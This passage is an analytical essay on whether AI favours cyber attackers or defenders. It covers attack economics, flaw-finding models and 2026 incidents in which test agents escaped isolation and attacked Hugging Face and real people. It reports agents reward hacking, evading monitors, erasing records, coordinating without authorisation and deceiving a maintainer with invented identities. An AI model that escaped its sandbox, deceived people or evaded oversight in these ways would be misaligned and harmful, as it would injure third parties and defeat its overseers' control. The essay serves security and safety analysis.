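Cheap attacks may also be easy to block. TechRadar quotes Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck as saying that the agents in Taiwan "invented nothing new" and got in through familiar failures, such as weak checks on identity. Ordinary precautions reduce p in the formula, and in the invented example, cutting p to an eighth would remove the profit even at $5 an attempt. But a government had not fixed these failures even though they were already familiar, and a small hospital is likely to have more of them.

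### Failures that attackers can afford

Attackers can often tolerate the mistakes that language models make. Carlini and colleagues write that if 10 percent of attempted exploits fail because the model reported a vulnerability that doesn't exist, the attacker loses only 10 percent of the potential return. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) similarly argues that attacks attempted on a massive scale can be profitable even at low success rates.

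Splunk's *How Agentic AI Reshapes Security Economics*, a blog post from a security software vendor, contrasts attackers, who can tolerate an AI that fails 95 percent of the time, with defenders, who can't tolerate one that fails 5 percent of the time. These percentages are illustrative, not measured, but the defenders' difficulty is real. A monitoring system that wrongly flagged 5 percent of 100,000 harmless events a day would produce 5,000 false alarms, too many to investigate.

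Failed attacks still carry a risk for the attacker, however, because defenders can see them. Herley observes that attacks on a vast scale are very visible and alert both defenders and rival criminals. A spy who needs to stay hidden for months can't risk many failures either. Herley also suggests using fake bank accounts, much like the decoys that SANS recommends, to waste an attacker's effort. Wasted effort matters less when it costs $5, but a fake account can also raise an alarm when somebody accesses it.

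Defenders can also tolerate failure in some of their work. An agent that searches a company's code for flaws and finds nothing 95 percent of the time is still useful if somebody can check its findings with little effort. The argument that attackers can tolerate failure better is much stronger for decisions that affect running systems, such as which users to block or which patches to install.

### Law and procedure

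DeMeo and Washington, in *Automating the Cyber Kill Chain With Agentic AI*, argue that attackers without legal constraints gain a dramatic advantage in time and scale by letting AI act without human involvement. A company doing the same must consider privacy law, its own rules on AI, and who is liable if an agent shuts down the wrong system. Splunk estimates that an attacker can set up an AI system in an afternoon to a few days for hundreds of dollars at most, while a company needs months or more than a year and at least six figures. According to Martin, Chismon of the National Cyber Security Centre expects AI-enabled attacks to grow because defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

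Companies can avoid some of this delay by deciding in advance what an agent may do without asking, for example disconnecting a single laptop. Breaking the law also puts attackers at a disadvantage. Csernatoni and Pawlak point out that attackers depend on other people's AI models, computing, hosting and payment services, and might lose access to any of them. A criminal with an open-weight model doesn't need the AI company, but still needs somewhere to run the model and a way to collect the money.

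### Whether the shift has begun

*Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power* (Kapko, 2026) reports that by August 2026 researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks thought attackers had gained the advantage. The company sells defences against such attacks, and a month later Martin still reported no rise in attacks comparable to the rise in patches. On 21 October, however, *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that experts blamed new models for an increase in attacks and that hackers were becoming "AI agent babysitters".

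The formula suggests why an increase might come late. In the invented example, an attempt on each victim is worth only $40, so nothing would change for them if the cost of an attack fell from $500 to $50. If it then fell to $30, they would all be worth attacking. Real targets vary, so the change would be less abrupt, but many of the newly profitable ones would be small organisations that may never recognise or report an attack by an agent.

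Schneier has taken a milder view since the October essay. In April, Schneier and Raghavan (2026) wrote in *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* that they did not expect autonomous hacking to give either side a permanent advantage. They thought AI would favour "the defense eventually, probably", perhaps after a few years of constant hacks. They were most hopeful about phones, web browsers and major internet services, which are easy to update, and less hopeful about internet-connected cars, electrical transformers and lampposts.

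## The view that defenders gain most in the end

Schneier's "the defense eventually, probably" is close to the position of the companies that build the strongest models. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. The company kept the model off general release and, through Project Glasswing, gave about 50 partners early access so that they could repair important software first. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) expect defence to dominate in the long run but warn that "the transitional period will be fraught." Anthropic's June announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), ends with the hope of "a permanent advantage for defenders".

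OpenAI is at least as hopeful. Its April 2026 action plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, expresses confidence that "advanced AI can shift the balance toward defense rather than offense". After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman wrote in *The Defender's Window* that security was still a game of cat and mouse, but that AI might change its economics in ways that "fundamentally advantage defenders".

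Hugging Face drew a similar lesson from being attacked. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere" in a statement that OpenAI (2026) published. When the company's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the providers' safeguards blocked them because the requests were full of real attack data and the filters couldn't distinguish investigators from intruders. The staff switched to an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and did in hours what would usually take days. Hugging Face added that this was not an argument against safeguards.

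Some software makers are more hopeful still. In its April release, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 271 flaws found by Mythos Preview, more than 20 times its monthly average. "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively," said Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer. The quotation comes from an Anthropic product page, *Defense at the pace threats now demand*, and both Anthropic and OpenAI sell the tools they recommend. But DeepLearning.AI, which has less at stake, also expected defenders to gain the upper hand in the long term, even though its newsletter article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* said the model's limited release had "elements of a publicity stunt".

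### What owners can do that intruders cannot

A company can search its software for flaws before anyone outside has a copy. Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic give this advantage the most weight and expect defenders to use models to fix bugs "before new code ever ships". OpenAI's *Defense Factory*, a guide to automated repair, describes two structural advantages. Defenders can give their agents access to their source code, the form of a program that people write and edit, and they can use the newest models while attackers wait for open-weight ones to catch up.

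Access to source code gives defenders a limited advantage. Anyone can read the open-source code that many commercial products depend on, and OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face intrusion that advanced models can find new ways into real systems without source code. Defenders have a more reliable advantage in being able to check a program before its release, when attackers normally can't search it for flaws. Those checks would help even if both sides had equally good models.

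Anthropic's researchers also point to the history of fuzzers. When software makers first ran them on a large scale, people worried that attackers would use them to find flaws faster, and attackers did. Fuzzing has since become an essential part of defence. The precedent is encouraging, but a fuzzer only produces a crash, which an expert must then examine to see if it is useful in an attack, whereas a language model can do that work too.

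Schneier, in *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, observes that finding a flaw in order to fix it is easier for an AI than finding it and also exploiting it. This favours defenders for now, but Schneier expects the advantage to shrink. Anthropic's own tests suggest how fast that could happen. Claude Opus 4.6 turned a set of Firefox flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview, announced only weeks after Anthropic had called Opus 4.6 far better at fixing flaws than at exploiting them, produced 181 working exploits when the researchers repeated the experiment. (The test left out some of the browser's usual protections.)

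A software maker can also write one patch that protects everyone who installs it, whereas an attacker has to use an exploit on each victim. If a spy agency has kept the same flaw secret for years, it can no longer use that flaw against updated machines. Many of the flaws that Mythos Preview found were ten or twenty years old, and one had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

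Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, tested whether early access had helped, using data on all publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. Large US technology firms in Project Glasswing more than doubled their disclosures relative to Chinese and Russian firms without access, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, because firms disclosed many more flaws while the number exploited did not change. This is good evidence against the fear that many more disclosures would help attackers, at least in the first month, but it doesn't show that attackers succeeded less often than before. Some of the benefit may have spread to other companies, because outside researchers who hunt flaws for rewards found fewer in the Glasswing firms' code and reported more elsewhere.

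Defenders can also redesign the systems they own. Brockman asked an agent to assess the security of a simple personal website, and it found 13 weaknesses in about 15 minutes, including settings that would have let strangers forge email from Brockman's address. It fixed them over the next hour, partly by moving the site to a different host. For a whole company, Brockman recommends having agents look for accounts with more access than they need, and building systems in which several independent protections must fail before anything catastrophic can happen. Moving a hospital's patient records would be harder than moving a personal website, which has one owner who can approve every change in an afternoon.

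More ambitious redesigns might remove whole classes of flaw. Anthropic suggests using models to rewrite old programs in memory-safe languages, which prevent most errors in how a program uses memory. Brockman hopes that AI can prove mathematically that software is secure, a task that has been too hard for people. Cohen's theorem that no detector can judge every program correctly still allows a developer to write a particular program so that its safety can be proved. However, the proof covers only the properties that somebody has written down, which is much the same difficulty as with Evans's list of forbidden acts.

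### Why more effort on both sides might help attackers first

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, give a reason to expect defenders to have the advantage in the long run, after a bad period. They argue that the amount attackers must spend to overcome each dollar of defence can change as both sides spend more. Some earlier writers on war had assumed a fixed ratio, so that if $3 million of attack was just enough to overcome $1 million of defence, $6 million would be just enough to overcome $2 million.

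Garfinkel and Dafoe's simplest example is a country that builds a wall along its border. If it can afford to wall only half the border, invaders can go around the end. Twice the money closes the gap and gives much more than twice the protection. In 1940 Germany exploited such a gap in the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that did not extend along the Belgian border. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defenders would have done better if both sides had had twice the resources.

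They apply the same reasoning to zero-days. Suppose a program has N flaws, of which attackers find A and defenders find D. A flaw is useful to attackers only if defenders have missed it, so the average number of zero-days that attackers acquire is

A × (N − D) / N

The formula assumes that the two sides search independently, that nobody adds new flaws, and that each side's discoveries grow in proportion to its effort until it has found everything. In a program with 20 flaws, if each side finds two, attackers have 1.8 zero-days on average. If each finds ten, the average rises to five. It falls back to 1.8 if each finds 18, and to zero if each finds all 20.

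When both sides search only a little, they seldom find the same flaws, and extra effort gives attackers more flaws that defenders have missed. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this "gap exploitation". They call it "defensive saturation" when defenders approach complete coverage and attackers have less and less left to use. In 2005 the security specialist Eric Rescorla argued that hunting for flaws does defenders little good, because attackers are unlikely to have found the same ones. In the model, his argument holds at low levels of effort but not at high ones.

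The pattern doesn't hold for every kind of conflict. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect that if a warship and its attacker both fired more and more missiles, the attacker would keep gaining, because each interceptor can miss and the ship probably can't surround itself with a solid wall of them. Software seems to fit the theory better, since attackers can't exploit a flaw on a machine where it has been properly fixed.

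Garfinkel and Dafoe treat better tools for finding flaws as an increase in effort on both sides. All else being equal, automation would help attackers at first and defenders later. But they call the short-run effect ambiguous, because highly developed tools may tend to find the same flaws, and any overlap favours defenders. That overlap could matter a lot if attackers and defenders search with the same few models.

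### A program with 20 flaws

The following toy model is a made-up illustration and does not come from their paper. It gives the chance that attackers have any way in at all, which is often what a victim cares about. A program has 20 flaws. Each side independently finds each flaw with the same probability p, and defenders repair everything they find. Attackers hold a particular flaw if they find it and defenders miss it, which has probability p(1 − p). The chance that they hold at least one of the 20 is

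1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^20

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw (p) | Chance that attackers hold at least one unrepaired flaw |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 50% | over 99% |
| 90% | 85% |
| 95% | 62% |
| 99% | 18% |

The table runs from a case where attackers find almost nothing to one where defenders miss almost nothing. Defenders benefit only very late. Even when each side finds nine flaws in ten, attackers are as likely to have a way in as when each finds one in ten, because they need only one flaw that defenders missed.

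A head start makes a large difference for defenders. If they find 90 percent of flaws while attackers find only 10 percent, the attackers' chance is about 18 percent, the same as when both sides find 99 percent. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy paper from October 2026, calls the present a "defender's window", in which AI can give defenders "a meaningful but potentially temporary advantage." Trusted access, which gives vetted defenders a model with fewer refusals, is meant to use that window.

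The lead may not last long. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. Brockman wrote that by August open-weight models were only a few months behind the best in hacking ability. Later that month, more than 100 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, called for a surge in cyberdefence, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*.

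### New code, missing repairs and stolen passwords

The toy model has a fixed number of flaws, but developers keep changing real software. Suppose both sides find 99 percent of flaws, and an update then adds one that defenders have not yet looked for. The attackers' chance of having a way in rises from 18 percent to over 99 percent. This is why Garfinkel and Dafoe made their forecast conditional on defenders finding most of their flaws faster than developers add new ones. Brockman writes that OpenAI is starting to train models to write "superhumanly secure code", aiming to eliminate some classes of flaw from new software. That would help defenders, but other classes would remain.

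A better model can also find more flaws in unchanged code. Mozilla had already released fixes for the flaws that Opus 4.6 found in Firefox when Mythos Preview led to the discovery of 271 more. The next generation of models may find many flaws in a program that seemed almost clean when the previous generation checked it, which would put its owner back in the middle of the table.

Repairs also have to reach the machines that need them. If a computer has a one-in-ten chance of missing each repair, the attackers' chance at p = 99 percent rises from 18 to about 90 percent. Often there is no repair to install. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the potential vulnerabilities it had found, partly because people were checking the serious reports before sending them out. By June the Glasswing partners had found more than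 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic described verifying, disclosing and patching as the bottleneck. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that experts were still complaining about this bottleneck in October.

OpenAI acknowledges that many smaller hospitals, school districts and water utilities lack the capacity to operate the strongest models themselves. It proposes to reach them through security companies and government programmes, so their protection would depend on how well those intermediaries do the work.

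An attacker with a valid password may not need a software flaw. OpenAI later found that, during the Hugging Face intrusion, its models used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services. Better code would not have kept them out. Agents can help defenders find exposed passwords and unnecessary permissions, but OpenAI lists weak access controls among the problems that have persisted for decades.

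### The period in between

The toy model also leaves out how long the two sides will stay at each level of skill, and Anthropic puts no date on "eventually". The dangerous range is wide, since attackers have at least an 85 percent chance for any p from 10 to 90 percent. Owners will also get through it at different speeds. Attackers can choose the ones furthest behind, and a later patch won't recover what they steal in the meantime.

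Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced defensive tools. At the time, Project Glasswing was expanding from about 50 partners to about 200. Anthropic has since widened access again, but most of the people who would have to repair the world's software were not among the first to get it.

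## The view that self-directed agents are unlike malware

The first three views assume that somebody wants the attack to happen. A virus carries out its author's plan, and whether an attack is profitable depends on what the criminal spends and earns. Supporters of the fourth view think this assumption fails for agents, because an agent that chooses its own steps may attack someone nobody meant to harm.

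When an agent directs itself, arrests and threats can influence only its operator, who may run it more carefully. Precautions that make a victim not worth a criminal's effort may not deter an agent that is only trying to finish its task.

For years this was mostly speculation. In July 2026, agents under test attacked real targets in two incidents, one at OpenAI and one at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI).

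### What a fully independent attacker would need

In March 2026 a group of researchers described what they called "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents". They meant systems that could plan and carry out complex attacks on well-defended networks for weeks or months without continuous human oversight. Such an agent would be as capable as a sophisticated criminal group, and possibly an intelligence agency. Skill at breaking in would not be enough, because the agent would also have to keep itself going. The researchers listed five things it would have to do:

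- set up and maintain the computers it runs on
- coordinate many copies of itself
- obtain computing power and money
- avoid detection and shutdown
- adapt to new defences and improve its own abilities

A helpful operator can do some of this for the agent, such as renting the servers. But everything a person does for the agent gives investigators something to trace, so even spies and criminals have a reason to prefer an agent that needs less help. An agent that had escaped its operator's control would have to do everything on the list itself.

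The researchers expected these agents to intensify competition between states by reducing the labour that cyberattacks require, although fear of escalation would still restrain governments. As costs fell, a mid-level criminal gang might gain skills once limited to the US National Security Agency's elite hackers. Whether this proved disastrous would depend largely on how well organisations such as regional utilities and hospitals improved their defences in response.

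They also described two less certain but potentially catastrophic outcomes. An attack on military computers might accidentally spread to systems connected with nuclear weapons, leaving little time to calm the crisis. Operators might also lose control of their agents, which could then survive and carry out attacks on their own. The researchers thought this unlikely with the earliest agents, since a rogue agent would have to support itself, stick to its own objectives and resist efforts to stop it.

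They suggested 2028 to 2030 as a reasonable guess for when the technology might be feasible. They assumed that AI's ability at hacking tasks would keep doubling about every eight months, or increase eightfold in two years. They called this a naive extrapolation. Success on test tasks may also be a poor predictor of whether an AI can run a campaign for months.

Malware has had effects its makers did not intend before. The Morris worm of 1988 disabled about a tenth of the computers then on the internet, and the NotPetya malware of 2017 spread more widely than its operators seem to have expected. But in both cases somebody had released a program designed to spread, and it used methods its makers had given it. The agents at OpenAI found their own methods and chose their own target.

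### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face found the intruder before anyone knew where it came from. The company was using a language model to pick out real warnings from its security records. Several of those warnings together showed that somebody had got into the production systems that run its public service and had moved between them over a weekend.

The staff then gave the intruder's log of more than 17,000 events to their own AI agents. These agents reconstructed the order of events, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoys. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent system had driven the intrusion "end to end". The intruder had reached some internal data and credentials, but the company found no tampering with its public models and datasets. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

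Hugging Face didn't know which model was responsible. In its announcement, the company discussed whether "the attacker" had used an open-weight model or got round the safeguards on a commercial one. In both cases, it understandably assumed that a person had set out to attack it.

OpenAI didn't know either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data. Two days later a security alert led its staff to a test still running in its research systems. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials in files the test's agents had saved, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own models were the intruders.

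In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent has to exploit a known flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking so that it could measure the models' full capabilities. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they got out of their test environment by exploiting flaws that the environment's makers did not know about.

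From 11 to 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face, using passwords that other people had exposed publicly, along with further unknown flaws. According to OpenAI, they ran their own code on 41 production servers, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. An unreleased research model did most of this. Agents using GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI already offered to customers, also took part.

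The first reports suggested that one or two agents were involved. The evaluation group METR and the research organisation Redwood Research later investigated with OpenAI's cooperation. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that they counted about 700 agents attacking Hugging Face over six days, and some 1,200 exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that no one at OpenAI had authorised.

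OpenAI had seen earlier signs of this. Its staff noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call traced it to the agents but decided not to stop the test. In early July the agents' activity brought down an internal service, which OpenAI repaired before resuming its tests on 7 July. The agents reached the internet again the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* adds that the agents also broke into OpenAI's own research systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from its security monitoring tool.

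### Why the agents kept going

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board were among these 198. Agents stuck on these tasks rarely gave up, and some turned to riskier methods as they spent more effort.

Most of them had already worked out the flag from material on the internet. But they had also read that the test's scoring program would check whether they had got it in the intended way, so they carried on attacking Hugging Face for days in the hope of getting round this check. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check, so the continued attacks didn't improve their scores.

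A criminal with the same information would probably have stopped. In the formula p × Y > C, Y was zero once an agent had the flag, and C was a great deal of OpenAI's computing time. The agents responded to incentives but misjudged them. Making an attack unprofitable won't stop an attacker that is mistaken about what it would gain.

OpenAI traces the behaviour partly to training. Developers train models by rewarding them for completing tasks, and a model sometimes earns the reward by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating had increased during training runs that contributed to the research model.

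The agents also influenced each other. One paused after recognising that its instructions covered a test target, not Hugging Face. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission, though no human had given any. Some agents left the board instead, including one that described the attack as "clearly unethical". Others rejected a proposal to email a dataset's owner under a pretext, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. These agents responded differently to much the same situation, so a defender who knew the model and the goal still couldn't have predicted which ones would attack.

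Damage does not seem to have been the agents' goal. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had run every destructive command to the company's cloud service only as a simulation. This restraint was fortunate for Hugging Face, but the company had no part in designing it and could not have counted on it.

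### The AI Security Institute's test

Between 25 and 28 July, agents in a British government test targeted real people. AISI, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, was comparing two simulated networks that agents had to break into. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times with their developers' cyber filters off and, unlike OpenAI, deliberately gave them internet access.

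AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions that the agents took outside the test, in ten of the runs. Claude Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that those 17 occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs, about one in five.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI's security team noticed suspicious traffic on 28 July and stopped the tests within an hour. The institute found no evidence of real harm.

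This happened partly because the task was, again, very hard. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not succeed without going beyond the test. But Mythos 5 also attacked outsiders in runs where it had all it needed to solve the task properly.

It is harder to tell whether the model thought the people were real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined this by recreating the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though Mythos 5 was worse. These results make it difficult to excuse the original attack as an honest mistake.

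Anthropic had reached much the same conclusion about an earlier incident. It searched its records for tests that had accidentally reached the real internet, and found four in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other people's systems. In one, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. When Anthropic later reran parts of the test with more signs that the internet was real, Mythos 5 mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

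In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target in its exercise. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was a permitted target. The company was attacked only because of its name, so it could not have foreseen the attack by assessing who its enemies were.

### Agents that spread by themselves

These agents of 2026 were in one respect easier to stop than the Morris worm of 1988, because they all ran on computers that belonged to the people testing them. Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it could stop the test and cut off access to the model, though this took some time. The company reported by 23 July that it had shut down everything using that family of models, then found one more version running on 29 July. The worm's copies ran on its victims' own machines, so no single owner could shut them all down.

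An agent that copied itself from one victim to another would lose that weakness. Researchers have tested parts of this idea. In 2024 a group published Morris II and tried it on email assistants built on three language models. In the tests it spread between assistants, sent spam and extracted personal data. Although it is named after the 1988 Morris worm, Morris II is closer to an old-fashioned virus, because its designers chose what it would do and the assistants only carried it out.

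In 2026 researchers at the University of Toronto built a worm on an open-weight model. Such a worm would not depend on an AI company that could close its account. But language models need far more memory and computing power than an ordinary worm. The SQL Slammer worm was less than 400 bytes and could run on any vulnerable machine it reached, while a useful language model takes up gigabytes and runs badly or not at all on most office computers.

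Of the March researchers' five requirements, the agents in the July incidents did best at coordination. They divided up the work and shared what they found, although some got in each other's way. They used other people's accounts to store data and tools. In the AISI test, one agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and followed.

The agents were much worse at supporting themselves. OpenAI and AISI supplied the computing power, and none of the agents could have lasted for months without somebody else's machines. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, but it failed to get any and found a free service instead. Some of OpenAI's agents tried to erase or alter records of their work, mainly to fool the scoring program. Agents could use the same skill against human investigators, so this is probably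 the most worrying of the partial successes.

Yet they still attacked real organisations. In the March forecast, loss of control would become a serious danger once agents could sustain themselves. The July incidents suggest that unauthorised attacks can come earlier, from agents that depend entirely on operators who aren't watching them closely enough.

### Tests with the safeguards off

The usual reply is that these were hacking tests, run without the protections that customers' models have. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to conduct a cyberattack. AISI knew of no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing. When OpenAI gave its models the standing instructions and software ChatGPT normally uses, their tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym fell, in some cases by a hundredfold or more.

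This argument has considerable merit. The agents' operators had told them to hack a test target, and the agents hacked other people's systems on the way. That is very different from an agent taking up crime for reasons of its own, so the phrase "an attack without an attacker" is slightly too strong for what happened.

But one of the early warnings at OpenAI came from an office task rather than a hacking test. On 8 May an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using online documents that it could not reach. OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible. After a long search for a solution, the agent tried to break through the restrictions on its internet access. It failed, and one failed attempt in training is weak evidence about ordinary use. Still, any customer's agent might be given an office task with a missing file.

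The test conditions are also less unusual than they sound. Developers remove safeguards from their most capable models to find out what those models can do, so each new generation goes through the same dangerous stage. This complicates the hope that defenders will benefit from having the best models first, because for several days in July the organisation with the head start had agents attacking Hugging Face.

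Another reply is that ordinary security would have limited the damage. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. OpenAI has a system that monitors its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not applied it to this test. OpenAI estimates that the system it now uses would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The SANS Internet Storm Center had already judged the techniques mundane, and OpenAI agrees that such groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions".

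This reply is right about the methods, but it overstates how well isolation works. OpenAI had isolated its test, but the agents escaped, and they escaped again after the company fixed the first weaknesses. Monitoring can also fail. People at OpenAI saw some of the activity in May and June but didn't understand what it meant. Anthropic's newer reasoning monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident when the company tried them on it, because the model's repeated claim to be in a simulation misled them too. Anthropic's other tools, which block dangerous actions as they happen, would have caught it.

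Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent such incidents as agents improve. UK AISI wrote that in its own case the margin was sometimes narrow and depended on human vigilance. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) argues that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected, and that developers also need to understand why models misbehave.

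Better training may help. Anthropic simulated one of its incidents and found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. The newer models did so only after stating that they were in a simulation, which was true in this case, so the 30 percent figure may overstate how often they would harm a real target. If it doesn't, that rate is far too high for an agent that thousands of people might run at once.

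The law can still pursue someone when there is no attacker. Axios reported that in August Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena over the Hugging Face incident, and that other states asked the company to preserve its internal documents. Such pressure can make a large American company more careful, but it would do less about an agent that runs on an open-weight model and whose operator nobody could identify.

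## How much of an attack agents carry out without people

Nobody ordered the attack on Hugging Face, but when criminals and spies use agents, a person at least chooses the goal. Published accounts disagree about how much more people have to do. This matters because skilled labour has been one of the main limits on how many attacks a group can run. Controlled tests give the clearest evidence of what agents can do alone, because the testers know what help they gave. Real attacks show what operators leave to agents, but outsiders usually depend on an investigator's account that they can't check.

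### Turning one flaw into an exploit

In 2024 Fang and colleagues tested an agent based on GPT-4 on 15 known vulnerabilities. The agent exploited 87 percent of them when given the published description of each flaw, but only one (7 percent) without the descriptions. This suggested at the time that an agent could use a flaw that had been explained to it but could rarely find one itself. The set was small and GPT-4 is long out of date, so the result is now mostly of historical interest.

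*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, May 2026) introduced the much harder test from which OpenAI's agents later escaped. Its 898 tasks come from real vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, and 193 in the core of the Linux operating system. The agent receives the program's source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. That input often only crashes the program, and the agent has two hours to turn it into an exploit that runs unauthorised code. Once the agent has the flag, another AI reads the record of the attempt to check that it used the intended flaw.

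Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks, about 17 percent, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120. Claude Opus 4.6, a few months older than Mythos Preview, succeeded on 15. These rates are lower than the 87 percent GPT-4 scored in 2024 because the tasks were harder, so a success rate means little without a description of what the agent had to do.

Some features of the test make the agents look weaker than they are. Mythos Preview retrieved the flag on 226 tasks, but 69 of these counted as failures because it used a different flaw from the one it had been given, which wouldn't matter to an attacker. In a few cases an agent decided that the given flaw was useless and went looking for a new one, something GPT-4 could hardly do. The two-hour limit was also tight. When Wang and colleagues allowed six hours, Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks near the end.

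The test was easy in another respect, because the main runs switched off protections that most computers have, such as loading programs at unpredictable places in memory. With these switched on, Mythos Preview could repeat only 45 of its 157 successes, and GPT-5.5 only 21 of 120. Some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit, so nobody knows the highest possible score.

In May, all the models together had solved 239 tasks. By July, only 198 tasks remained that no model had ever solved, according to OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident, so the other 700 had each been solved by at least one model. More attempts and longer time limits probably explain part of this increase, but a test on which the best model had earlier failed five times in six was already running out of unsolved tasks.

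### Crossing a whole network

To study what happens after an exploit gets an attacker into one machine, AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent must work through by itself. The first, The Last Ones, represents a company network and takes 32 steps to complete. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. It found that every tenfold increase in the computing power a model could use added about the same amount of progress, and the researchers saw no sign of this levelling off.

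None of the seven models finished the range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large international group of experts, therefore had good reason to conclude in February that AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks. Agents lost track of what they had already done, and simple errors could leave them stuck until a person helped.

That conclusion was out of date within about two months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in April, and that by May a later version had completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The later version also completed the institute's second range, which simulates industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts.

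The agents must have become much more reliable at each step, as a rough calculation shows. If an agent gets each step right 85 percent of the time, the better of the two rates estimated for Auto-GPT in 2023, and never recovers from a mistake, it will complete 32 steps about once in 180 attempts (0.85^32 is about 0.0055). To finish 6 times in 10, still without recovering from mistakes, it has to get each step right about 98.4 percent of the time. Real agents do recover from mistakes, so the true figure for each step is probably lower, although the February assessment had found that agents could not recover without help.

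The first ranges were still an easy test. Their networks were small, nobody defended them, the agent began with access to one machine, and AISI had planted a route for it to find. AISI said the results did not show how agents would perform against defended real-world systems.

AISI also tests models on shorter tasks, which it rates by how long a human expert would need. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes with a given reliability. In AISI's set-up, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete 80 percent of tasks that took an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the best models' time horizon was doubling every eight months, the rate that the March forecast of highly autonomous agents assumed. By February its estimate was 4.7 months. At that rate, the time horizon would grow about 34-fold in two years, rather than eightfold.

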